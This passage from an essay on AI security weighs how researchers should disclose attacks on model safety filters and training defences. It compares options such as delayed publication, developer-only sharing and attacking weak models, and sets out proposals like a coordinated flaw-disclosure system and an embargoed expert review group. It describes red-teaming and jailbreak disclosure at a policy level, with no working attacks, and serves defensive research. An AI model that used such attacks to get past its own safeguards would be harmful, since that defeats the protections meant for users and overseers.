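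A developer cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Delaying publication of an attack may give them time to add a filter or switch to another model, but anyone who wants to misuse the old copy can keep it indefinitely.

Closed models are in one respect easier to protect than deployed ciphers, because the developer runs every copy and can change a filter for all users at once or withdraw the model. Delaying publication of an attack by a few weeks may therefore allow enough time to fix a filter, though replacing a cipher across the internet would take far longer.

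### Options short of full disclosure

Someone who has attacked a safety technique has several options besides publishing everything immediately. Each costs the next designer something different.

| Option | Where it fits best | What the next designer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results without the methods | A working attack on released models that could cause serious harm | The reason for the failure, and a way to test whether a new design shares it |
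| Share the methods only with developers | A weakness that a few companies can repair | Nearly everything, unless the designer works for one of those companies |
| Publish everything after a delay | A weakness in a closed model or filter that its developer can repair soon | Time. With a 90-day delay, someone starting a six-month project may learn of the weakness halfway through |
| Attack a model too weak to do harm, then publish everything | A training method that others may adopt | Confidence that larger models fail in the same way |

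The reason for a failure is often more useful than its size. LOKI97's designers could set better aims because Knudsen had explained what was wrong with LOKI91's key schedule. TAR's designers traced their misleading results to a software bug after Qi and colleagues showed that the order of the training examples mattered. If Qi and colleagues had reported only a higher score, the designers might have blamed the grader or a stronger attacker, and other teams might have repeated the mistake.

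Researchers can often explain a failure without releasing a working attack, as Cunningham and colleagues did for Anthropic's earlier filters. But outsiders cannot confirm from an explanation alone that the researchers found the right cause, so someone independent still needs to see the attack.

Sharing attack methods only with developers relies heavily on their good faith. A company may train its model to resist only the reported examples, and it has a commercial reason not to warn competitors. Whoever found the attack can reduce these risks by setting a publication date before handing over the details.

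Researchers can publish the most when they attack a weak model, provided they first check whether the attack also works on other models. They could privately try it on several released models and, if it works on any of them, treat it as an attack on a deployed system. Another way to avoid the danger is to give attackers a harmless target, such as the secret in SaTML's contest.

### Proposals and practice in 2026

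*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a disclosure system for AI flaws modelled partly on software security. Researchers would file standardised reports and follow agreed rules of engagement, so that companies could more easily reproduce flaws and decide which are urgent. Companies would run disclosure programs that cover a wide range of flaws and offer researchers a safe harbour. New infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers.

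This last proposal addresses attacks that carry over between models. A researcher would not need to guess which companies to contact, and a company could not keep a shared weakness from its competitors. But a central collection of working attacks would attract thieves. The organisation running it would need strict limits on who could read a report, and rules for cases where one recipient fixes the flaw and another does not.

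In 2026, publication still depends on the organiser and the target. Academics who retest models with downloadable weights generally publish their methods. Anthropic and Gray Swan keep most successful attacks private, though Gray Swan shared its whole prompt injection collection with the British and American government institutes. This lets the institutes compare failures across companies, which most designers of new defences cannot do.

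AI researchers could copy the arrangement Anthropic used for its lattice results. A standing group of outside experts would receive an attack under a short embargo, reproduce it, and publish an assessment on an agreed date. Even if the working examples had to stay secret, the group could confirm how serious the attack was, which kinds of safety technique it affected and why they failed. The experts would have to be free to publish a verdict the developer disliked. The experts, not the developer, should decide whether to extend the embargo, because a developer whose repair has failed will nearly always want more time.
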